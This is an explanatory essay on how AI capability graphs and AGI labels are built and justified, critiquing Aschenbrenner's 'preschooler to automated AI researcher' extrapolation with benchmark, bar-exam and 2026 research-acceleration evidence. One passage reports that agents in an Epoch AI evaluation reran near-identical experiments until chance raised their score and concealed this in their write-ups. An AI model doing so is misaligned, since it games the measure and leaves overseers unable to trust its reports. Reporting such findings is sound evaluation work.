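# AI capability graphs and levels of artificial general intelligence: whether the labels and extrapolations are justified

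## What a capability graph is and how to read one

A capability graph plots the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or a proxy for it, over time. Researchers and forecasters draw these graphs to show how fast AI is improving. Some then extend the line to estimate when AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI with roughly human breadth and level of ability. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner's graph in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the opening essay of *Situational Awareness*, rates past OpenAI models from "preschooler" to "smart high schooler" and extends the line to 2027.

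### The five parts

Every capability graph has a quantity on its vertical axis, labels beside some of the points, spacing between those labels, a line projected into the future, and an endpoint that the author calls AGI. Any of these five parts can be wrong even if the others are right. The height chart that parents pencil on a door frame has counterparts to all five and can illustrate how each goes wrong.

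When a parent marks a child's height on a door frame, the quantity is height in centimetres, measured directly with a tape. The labels are whatever the parent writes beside the marks. "Reaches the light switch" is easy to check, but "schoolchild" is looser because children start school at a set age whatever their height. The spacing between labels is meaningful if the tape sets it, but arbitrary if the parent writes "toddler", "schoolchild" and "teenager" at equal distances up the frame. A child who measures 86 centimetres at two and 110 at five has grown eight centimetres a year, and projecting that rate forward gives 214 centimetres at eighteen. If the parent draws an endpoint at 175 centimetres and labels it "grown-up", even a perfect forecast of the child's height would not show when the child will grow up, because adulthood is not defined by height.

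An AI graph may plot computing power or a test score, and its labels may be school ages or job titles. Often people have measured only the quantity on the axis, but readers can easily mistake the labels and the endpoint for measurements too because the axis shows real numbers.

### Inputs and results

How to read a capability graph depends heavily on what its axis measures. Some graphs plot an input, usually the computing power that goes into an AI system. Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which first used the term AGI, already cited the roboticist Hans Moravec for the view that simple extrapolations of computer power showed machines matching human brains, dollar for dollar, within a few decades. Aschenbrenner plots a refined measure called effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the savings from better algorithms. If a new method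 needs a tenth of the computation for the same performance, a system trained with it counts as ten times larger.

Inputs have a clear unit, and spending plans give some idea of where they are heading, but people buy computing power for the capability it provides. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) grant that inputs are comparatively easy to observe, but say that a given level of input does not fix a given level of capability. Forecasts based on when computers will match the brain are even more uncertain, because estimates of how much the brain computes differ by orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the step from that much computing to AGI is an assumption. Predicting capability from an input graph therefore requires a second curve, relating computing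 power to capability, which the graph's author may never draw.

Other graphs plot results, meaning how well systems do on tests. The axis might show the score on a single test, a combined figure from many tests, or the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Results measure ability more directly than inputs do, but they have problems of their own. One is saturation, where top scores get so high that the test no longer separates one system from another, and the graph goes flat whether or not the systems are still improving. Sarma and colleagues report that accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent for several models by 2024. A line with that slope would have passed 100 percent, the highest possible score, soon afterwards.

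### What a test score can tell

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the system's answer exactly matches the correct one.

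Testers call the link between task and phenomenon construct validity, meaning the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A perfect score on the written driving test is good evidence that someone knows the rules of the road but rather weak evidence that they can join a motorway in the rain. Bean and colleagues note that some AI benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so the question setters chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on these questions would not predict how it does with larger numbers.

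The same team had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentage is rough, but even a large error would leave many papers without such evidence.

Only 32.4 percent of the papers compared models with a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Labels such as "expert" or "high schooler" depend on this baseline, and the choice of group can determine whether a label fits. *Situational Awareness* reports that on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, people with PhDs in the relevant field scored about 80 percent, while PhDs from other sciences barely beat random guessing, even with Google and half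 an hour or more. The best model of the time scored about 60 percent, so whether it was at "PhD level" depends on which group of PhDs it is compared with.

*BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks for human comparison only to benchmarks that report human performance and explain how they obtained it, including whether the people were average or expert. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, recommends testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI system. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that the large international school surveys PISA and TIMSS underrepresent the world's variety in education, so a "human-level" claim based on them may be inaccurate.

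### Order and distance

The distances between the labels also need a justification. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because the runner in second place may have lost by a tenth of a second or by ten minutes. On an interval scale, equal distances stand for equal differences. The Celsius scale is an example, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. A straight line through labelled levels makes sense only if the levels sit on an interval scale. "Preschooler", "high schooler" and "expert" have an order, at least for people, but the labels don't define the distances between them.

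Even ranking AI systems by capability requires justification. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, borrows from the general theory of measurement the idea that a scale maps a relation in the world, such as "is at least as capable as", onto numbers. A meaningful scale exists only if the relation has certain properties. For instance, it must be transitive, meaning that if system A is at least as capable as B, and B is at least as capable as C, then A is at least as capable as C. This is usually safe to assume for a single skill. But if A is better at mathematics and B is better at reading images, there may be no fact about which is more capable overall until someone decides how to weigh the two skills. AI systems often have such a jagged profile, a mix of strengths and weaknesses unlike that of any person.

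Statistical models can turn many test scores into one number, and it is tempting to treat that number like a temperature. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and fits them to the scores with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 percent and α is the benchmark's slope, which reflects how widely its tasks spread in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. With a slope of 1 and the standard logistic curve, a lead of one unit gives about 73 percent and a lead of two units about 88. The paper concedes that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do, and uses one for simplicity's sake.

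*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a dispute over whether a one-unit step is the same amount of ability everywhere on that scale. Some researchers say it is, because in the formula above each extra unit multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Others reply that any change to the numbers that preserves their order yields an equally valid model. For example, three systems released a year apart might have capabilities 1, 2 and 3. If every capability and difficulty is squared and the curve is adjusted to match, the model predicts exactly the same test scores. But the capabilities are now 1, 4 and 9, so steady progress has become accelerating progress without any change in the data. A straight line on the graph therefore partly reflects the choice to define the unit by odds. Quantities such as time avoid this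 problem because an hour is always the same length, but doubling the length of a task doesn't necessarily double the ability it takes.

### Where the line ends

The endpoint depends on what AGI means, and people have used the term to mean several things. Gubrud, writing about war, described an AGI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include running a mine, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. The AGI would not have to be conscious. Burnell and colleagues omit the words "industrial or military" when they quote this definition, which makes it sound more like a statement about minds than it was. Gubrud also expected real systems to be only roughly human-like and to bypass human equivalence,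 which complicates plotting them against human stages.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition uses economic work as the standard instead of the brain, but it doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". OpenAI has not resolved these questions since. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

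Other definitions of AGI are based on human cognitive abilities. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties that an AGI should match, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. An earlier proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues uses a similar list to calculate a percentage called the AGI score. Google DeepMind's older framework, Levels of AGI, replaces the single threshold with a series of levels.

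Aschenbrenner defines AGI as a system that could take over basically any job a person can do remotely, and he allows that robotics may take longer. *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, defines it similarly but more strictly, as AI that can take over nearly all work that isn't physical and do it as well as an expert would, even when a project is complicated and lasts for months. It also lists purely financial definitions, such as $100 billion in profits.

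A system that works only through a computer might do nearly all office work as well as an expert and run a project for months, but follow moving objects in video worse than most adults and be unable to operate machinery. It would be AGI by METR's definition but not by the cognitive definition, because it falls below the typical adult in perception. It would also fail Gubrud's definition, because it could not fly the aircraft or work the mine. Whether it met the Charter's definition would depend on whether "most" work means most jobs, most hours or most wages, and on how much of the economy's work is physical. METR's definition is not always the easiest of the four to meet. A system that only matched the median adult in all ten faculties would satisfy a cognitive definition set at the median, but it would fail METR's because the median adult cannot do the work of an expert tax lawyer.

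Such differences change forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers that covered two similar-sounding targets. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labor.

They also affect whether AGI is still in the future. OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model, released on September 3, 2026. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found AI researchers divided. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, holds that today's systems still do not qualify, partly because they need to read the whole internet to learn what they know. Part of the disagreement is about how broad a system is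 and how good it is, which a single vertical axis combines even though a system can be superhuman and narrow, as a pocket calculator is.

Any capability graph raises two questions. The first is whether the graph supports its forecast, since a forecast can come true even when the graph doesn't support it. The child on the door frame may well be grown up at eighteen, as the parent predicted, but the ruler that gave 214 centimetres would still be a bad way to work that out. The second is what a level should mean. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) asks evaluators to state what a higher score is supposed to mean, because an average over test questions is different from an estimate of which skills a system has mastered, and a rise in one cannot be read as a rise in the other.

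## The 2024 graph from "preschooler" to "automated AI researcher"

Aschenbrenner drew his graph in June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI, where he had worked on keeping very capable AI systems under control. He had just founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to gain if investors took the forecast seriously. The line on the graph runs from GPT-2 in 2019 through GPT-4 in 2023 to the end of 2027, with labels from "preschooler" to "automated AI researcher". The essay gives nearly all the numbers used to draw the line, so readers can reproduce it.

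### Counting orders of magnitude

The extrapolation starts from estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, of how many arithmetic operations OpenAI used to train each model. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ operations. GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³, which is 75 times as many, or nearly two orders of magnitude more. The estimates for GPT-4 range from 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵, an increase of another 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, *Situational Awareness* puts the growth at roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude.

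Aschenbrenner calculates effective compute by multiplying this growth in computation by the efficiency gains from better algorithms, so their orders of magnitude add. A training run with 100 times the computation and algorithms 10 times as efficient counts as 1,000 times larger, or 2 + 1 = 3 orders of magnitude.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency are harder to estimate than growth in computing power, because the leading laboratories have stopped publishing their methods. Aschenbrenner relies on image recognition, where outsiders could follow the research. The computation needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard test in that field, fell by about half an order of magnitude a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Four years at that rate would yield a gain of two orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner allows for as little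 as one, because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and OpenAI reportedly finished the main training of GPT-4 in 2022, which left only about two years to develop new methods.

He repeats the exercise for the period up to the end of 2027. He thought two more orders of magnitude of training compute were very likely, since they would need a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He thought three were plausible, with a cluster costing $100 billion or more. The table shows how the pieces add up in orders of magnitude.

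| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 (best guess 2) |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6 (best guess 5) |
| Unhobbling (not on the graph) | from base model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

The best guess of five orders of magnitude means growth of 100,000 times. Two of the five come from algorithms, so the guess seems to depend on the $100 billion cluster as well.

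The low end of the range, three orders of magnitude, would be a much smaller step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If nearly all the algorithmic gains came after GPT-3, as Aschenbrenner suggests, then the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 alone took between 2.5 and 4 orders of magnitude. Three more would therefore repeat only that step, which he describes as going from "elementary schooler" to "smart high schooler".

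### Unhobbling

"Unhobbling" is Aschenbrenner's word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Language models used to answer hard mathematics problems immediately, without working through them. Researchers then began prompting them to write out their reasoning step by step, which is called chain of thought. Aschenbrenner estimates that this is equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning problems. Scaffolding is another technique, in which software has a model make a plan, try it and criticise the result. It raised GPT-4's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software engineering tasks, from about 2 percent to between 14 and 23 percent.

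He expected three further changes to turn chatbots into what he calls a "drop-in remote worker". The model would learn from a company's documents and conversations as a new employee does, operate a computer the way a person does, and think for much longer before answering. Assuming that a person thinks at about 100 words a minute, he equates the few hundred words that GPT-4 could usefully think through with a few minutes of human work, and millions of words with months. In experiments with the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play improved results as much as one more order during training. If language models traded off the two in the same way, going from hundreds of words to millions would have the same effect as about three orders of magnitude more training compute.

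The graph's vertical axis measures an input to training, and the line leaves out the changes that Aschenbrenner thinks will turn a model into a coworker. He notes in the caption that the graph shows only the growth of base models, meaning models before those changes.

By Aschenbrenner's own account, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 included major gains from unhobbling, which the graph's axis doesn't include. When METR tested GPT-4 on tasks that require acting over several steps, the base model succeeded on 5 percent, the version OpenAI released on 20 percent, and a version with better training, tools and scaffolding on nearly 40 percent. Training compute was almost the same for all three. Some of the distance between "preschooler" and "smart high schooler" therefore probably came from unhobbling.

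### The argument in four premises

The forecast follows from the graph only with the help of some premises, which Aschenbrenner spreads over several pages:

1. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, growth of 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude in effective compute took AI from "preschooler" to "smart high schooler".
2. Effective compute will grow by a similar amount by the end of 2027.
3. An equal number of orders of magnitude brings an equal step in ability.
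4. A step of that size beyond "smart high schooler" ends at AGI, meaning a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

Only premise 2 extrapolates something people have measured, at least roughly. The other premises depend on whether "smart high schooler" accurately describes GPT-4 and on how computing power converts into ability. They also depend on unhobbling keeping pace, because a model that only answers questions cannot do a researcher's job, however clever its answers are.

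The graph's endpoint, an automated AI researcher, is narrower than Aschenbrenner's other description of AGI as able to do basically any remote job. He treats automating AI research as enough because he expects millions of automated researchers to soon remove the remaining obstacles. A system could therefore reach the top of his graph before it could do some other remote jobs, such as accounting.

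Aschenbrenner calls the comparison with human intelligence "difficult and flawed" and warns that the forecast's error bars are large. His biggest worry is that AI developers will run out of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while one cleaned-up copy of a large part of the internet holds about 30 trillion, and repeating the same text many times soon stops helping. He sees "a very real chance things stall out", though he guesses that the laboratories will find a way around the shortage. Even if companies kept buying chips, a shortage of text would weaken premise 3, because each further order of magnitude would add less ability than the one before.

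He also does not expect the straight line to go on for long. In an addendum he estimates more than ten orders of magnitude of growth over the 2020s, compared with one to one and a half per decade from traditional improvements in computer chips. By the early 2030s, he argues, the largest clusters will cost about as much as companies or countries can afford, and chip designers will have used up the one-off gains from specialising their chips for AI. If AGI has not arrived in five to ten years, it might be a long way off. He concludes that forecasters should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude, not over years. Someone who thinks AGI could take anywhere from three to twelve more orders should put much of the probability on this decade, because so many of those orders fall within it.

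### Orders of magnitude of what?

Critics of the essay complain that the meaning of "order of magnitude" changes. It first means tenfold growth in training operations, then also covers better algorithms and unhobbling, and finally refers to the models' capability. They also point out that one of the charts doesn't make clear what its vertical axis measures.

Aschenbrenner's defenders reply that the essay does define the unit. They say it converts every improvement into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect, and compute is measured in operations, which can be counted. They concede that his figures for unhobbling are hand-wavy, but argue that the gains can be real even if they are hard to measure.

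The reply is convincing for raw computing power. For algorithms, it holds only relative to a chosen test, because a method might cut the compute needed tenfold on one test and threefold on another. The gains from unhobbling vary even more. An Epoch AI survey that Aschenbrenner cites found that such techniques typically improve performance as much as 5 to 30 times more compute would, depending on the technique and the benchmark, and he admits that these gains are hard to put on the same scale as those from compute and algorithms.

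The defenders' definition also does not answer the critics' last complaint. Even if everyone agreed on how to count orders of magnitude, the count would measure only compute. Calling five orders of magnitude "another GPT-2-to-GPT-4-sized" jump in quality assumes that equal steps in compute give equal steps in ability, which is premise 3 and needs its own evidence.

### Compute and algorithms since 2024

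Just over a year remains before Aschenbrenner's deadline. The growth of effective compute is the easiest of his premises to check, although companies now publish little about their training runs. In mid-2025, public estimates put xAI's Grok 3 about 0.4 orders of magnitude above his trend for raw training compute, and several other leading models 0.2 to 0.5 below it. The construction needed for further growth has largely gone ahead. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of the evidence up to May 21, 2026, rates most of his technology and infrastructure forecasts as fulfilled, supported or on track, including his view that electricity would hold back US construction more than chips would. His political forecasts have done much worse, but none of the four premises depends on them.

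It is less clear how much growth would count as a repeat of the past. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) puts the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 21,000 times, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. That is slightly below the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range and about a fifth of the 100,000 times he forecast for the next step. If this figure is right, repeating the earlier jump would need less growth than he predicted.

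The best recent evidence on progress that doesn't come from raw compute is from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing staff. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. According to findings quoted in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026), this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

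Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning in full.

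Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that a doubled overall pace would imply algorithms improving two to three times as fast as before. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Aschenbrenner's rates can illustrate her reasoning. Under them, compute and algorithms each add half an order of magnitude a year, for a total of one. If the total doubles to two while compute still adds a half, algorithms must add one and a half, which is three times their old rate.

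Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model from economics gives

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If computing power for experiments stays the same, making research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as they would be without AI. The two figures are similar, but the comparison is rough because Cotra calls hers very uncertain and people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

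This evidence supports the premise that effective compute would keep growing, and suggests that algorithmic progress may have been faster than Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude a year. It cannot show that equal steps in compute produce equal steps in ability. METR measured benchmark results, and Cotra infers algorithmic progress from them by treating capability and effective compute as the same quantity, so her calculation assumes premise 3.

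### The arrival of agents

Aschenbrenner's most impressive forecasts are about things the graph doesn't show. He wrote that models would gain enormously from thinking longer, and a few months later OpenAI released o1, which does that. Other companies followed. He also expected models to master GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, within a generation or two. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that by May 2026 GPT-5 had scored 88.4 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 94.3 percent, both above the roughly 80 percent that specialists score.

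By contrast, AGI Friday called GPT-4.5 underwhelming in 2025 and thought the extra year was proving Aschenbrenner wrong about base models. But it judged o3, a successor to o1, to be at least as big a leap as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. It then asked whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if the whole jump in capability arrived on time but came from unhobbling.

If most of the improvement came from unhobbling, Aschenbrenner's forecast would still be supported, since he said that unhobbling would matter as much as the growth of base models. The graph would be much less well supported. It shows base models reaching "automated AI researcher" after growing by five orders of magnitude, and this outcome wouldn't show whether that much growth is enough. Unhobbling and base model growth are also getting harder to separate. Aschenbrenner thought of unhobbling as needing little computing power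 compared with the main training run, but AI companies have since moved a growing share of their computing power into the later stages of training, where models learn to reason and use tools by trial and error. An analyst could count that as unhobbling or as compute, and the choice changes how accurate the graph appears.

Aschenbrenner was right to expect systems that work on a task for a long time instead of just answering a question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was still below the staff's total working time. An hour of an agent's time may accomplish much more or much less than an hour of a person's, so the ratio doesn't mean that agents do three quarters of the work.

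### How much AI research AI now does

By the AI companies' own accounts, the graph's endpoint, a system that can fully do the work of an AI researcher, does not yet exist. OpenAI says it has built a "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning is only a tiny share of what the agents write. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

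The trend is steep, though. According to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete on their own rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied widely by type of work, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them, and 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to fix.

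Different measures of the same change at Anthropic give very different results. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic (2026) warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Staff put their own productivity at 12 times the unaided level, and METR puts the company's overall progress at about twice its earlier pace. These figures are compatible if progress requires more than code and labour. Someone who saw only the first two would greatly overestimate how much faster the models are improving.

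METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, but saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. His reply, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), repeats METR's judgement that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless calls it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

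Epoch AI tested the graph's endpoint more directly by giving agents a whole research project. In the evaluation, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new way of improving a trained model. Their techniques were compared with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved at most 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and seems to have been copied from earlier work.

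Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither was open about this in its write-up. Newer models that apparently remembered the published method still could not match it, which suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast. Their early results cover only one project, so an agent that failed at it might do better at other kinds of research.

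OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, three months after Aschenbrenner's deadline, and expects it to work under human supervision. Cotra, writing in November 2026, thinks progress could be much faster. If AI helps improve AI, and the better AI speeds up research further, a naive extrapolation of METR's result reaches superintelligence within a year. Aschenbrenner's forecast would then come true just in time, but by a different route. His graph shows steady growth up to 2027, and he expected the feedback to start once AI could do a researcher's whole job. At Anthropic, it seems to have started while people were still directing the work.

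## Whether school-age labels describe AI systems

Aschenbrenner's first premise depends on whether GPT-4 was about as able as a smart high schooler. His main evidence was a set of exams that OpenAI gave the model in 2023.

### From a score to a kind of person

Turning an exam score into a label takes three steps. Testers give a model an exam written for people and mark its answers. They then look up what share of the human candidates scored lower, which gives a percentile. These steps are mostly calculation, but the last requires someone to judge what kind of person would usually reach that percentile.

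OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results for more than thirty exams and exercises. The percentile varies enormously from one to the next:

| Exam | What it is | GPT-4's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | language test for applicants to graduate school | about 99th |
| SAT Math | mathematics test for university applicants | about 89th |
| AP Biology | university-level exam for high schoolers | 85th to 100th |
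| AMC 12 | mathematics competition, up to twelfth grade | 45th to 66th |
| AP English Literature | university-level exam for high schoolers | 8th to 22nd |
| AMC 10 | mathematics competition, up to tenth grade | 6th to 12th |
| Codeforces | programming contests | below 5th |

AP exams have only five grades, so each grade covers a range of percentiles. OpenAI extrapolated the two AMC figures and warns that they are very uncertain.

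Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4 beat the vast majority of high schoolers on everything from AP exams to the SAT. That is true of most of the results but not of the two AP English exams, where GPT-4 got a 2 out of 5, the same grade as its predecessor GPT-3.5. Depending on which test they looked at, someone could have called GPT-4 anything from a beginner (Codeforces) to a brilliant graduate student (GRE Verbal).

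The labels for the earlier models have even less support. *Situational Awareness* calls GPT-2 a preschooler because it occasionally wrote a coherent paragraph, which would have been impressive from a preschooler, and calls GPT-3 an elementary schooler because it could write basic poetry and simple code. These labels rest on impressions of the models' best outputs. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-2 wrote a passable paragraph about the American Civil War, which no preschooler could do, but the model could barely count to five, which many preschoolers can do.

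### The bar exam percentile

GPT-4's most famous result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, which law graduates in many American states must pass to practise. It scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the percentile's source. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI didn't explain its calculation. The figure roughly matches a chart for the February 2019 sitting of a similar exam in Illinois, but most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. On the chart for a July sitting, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

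Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 would rank among people taking the exam for the first time. He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve around the published average, and worked out its width from New York's pass rate. This put GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile. About 31 percent of first-time candidates on this curve score below 270, the most common pass mark. Excluding them, GPT-4 beats 31 of every 69 people, or 45 percent, which is slightly worse than the typical person who passed. On the essays alone, it was at the 15th percentile of those who passed.

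GPT-4's score is 298 in all of these comparisons, and only the group of people changes. The exact percentiles depend on Martínez's assumptions, but his main point doesn't. A group made up largely of people who have failed the bar exam is the wrong one to use for comparing a model with lawyers.

The score also depends on how testers ask the questions. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's result on the multiple-choice half almost exactly, at 75.6 percent correct. Accuracy fell to 70.9 percent when he gave it only an instruction to answer, and rose to 79.5 percent when he added worked examples. Among people who passed the exam, those two scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. The essay score is even less reliable, because the lawyers who marked the essays had no official marking scheme and no reported training in grading the exam.

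### Why an exam can suit students but not a model

Exam writers choose questions that separate one candidate from another, so they leave out whatever all the candidates can already do. An exam for law graduates, for example, doesn't ask them to count the coffee mugs in a photograph. Examiners can safely assume that the candidates have such abilities, but they can't assume this of a language model, because it did not acquire its abilities in the order that people do.

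People who do well on an exam also tend to have abilities it doesn't test. Someone who has passed the bar exam can almost certainly remember what a client said yesterday, notice that the client is upset, and admit to not having read a case. Law firms can rely on these untested abilities because they are hiring people. Even for people, the exam is an imperfect guide. Martínez points out that it covers general principles instead of the law of any particular state, and that lawyers don't spend their days answering multiple-choice questions. Researchers established whatever link exists between the exam and the job by observing people, so their findings don't show that the link holds for models.

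Exam scores are also hard to interpret because a model may have seen the questions, or similar ones, in its training data. OpenAI found that a minority of the questions had appeared in GPT-4's training data, so it scored each exam with and without them and reported the lower result. This is a sensible precaution against copied questions, but it works less well against reworded ones. Martínez adds that GPT-4 in effect took a closed-book exam as an open-book one, because its training data included so much legal text.

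It is hard to argue, though, that today's best models do well on school exams only because they have seen the answers. In November 2026 a reporter gave Claude Opus 5.5 the new edition of South Korea's university entrance exam, whose questions are unlikely to have been in the model's training data. It answered all 74 of the English reading and mathematics questions correctly (The Korea Times, *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math CSAT questions*, 2026). This was not a controlled test, and the free version of ChatGPT got only 32 of the 46 mathematics questions right.

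### When equal scores mean equal ability

Comparing two groups on one test requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same ability get the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. Psychologists check for it when they move a test from one country or language to another, and *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) argues that they also need to check for it when they give models a test designed for people.

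Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, explain the idea with a simple formula:

score = α + λ × ability + noise.

Here α is the score someone with zero ability would get, and λ is the number of points each extra unit of ability adds. The test is invariant only if α, λ and the noise are the same in both groups.

Suppose an exam is supposed to measure how well someone solves unfamiliar mathematics problems, on a scale from 0 to 10. For students, α is 20 and λ is 8. A language model has read thousands of similar exams, so it can get many points from recall alone. For models, α is 60 and λ is 4. Ignoring the noise, the same scores then correspond to different abilities:

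| Exam score | Student's ability | Model's ability |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | (80 − 20) / 8 = 7.5 | (80 − 60) / 4 = 5 |
| 92 | (92 − 20) / 8 = 9 | (92 − 60) / 4 = 8 |

A model that scores 80 appears to have the same ability as a student at 7.5, but its ability is only 5. A rise from 80 to 92 reflects a gain of 1.5 units of ability in a student but 3 in a model, so a reader who treated models like students would also underestimate the model's progress by half. If α differed but λ were the same, readers could compare improvements between the groups but not levels, and a capability graph with human labels requires both comparisons.

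To test for invariance, researchers fit the formula separately to the answers of many people and many models, then check whether the fitted numbers match. Sühr and colleagues say this is difficult for AI because nobody has settled what counts as a representative sample of models. Public leaderboards list thousands of models, but many are variants of a few originals.

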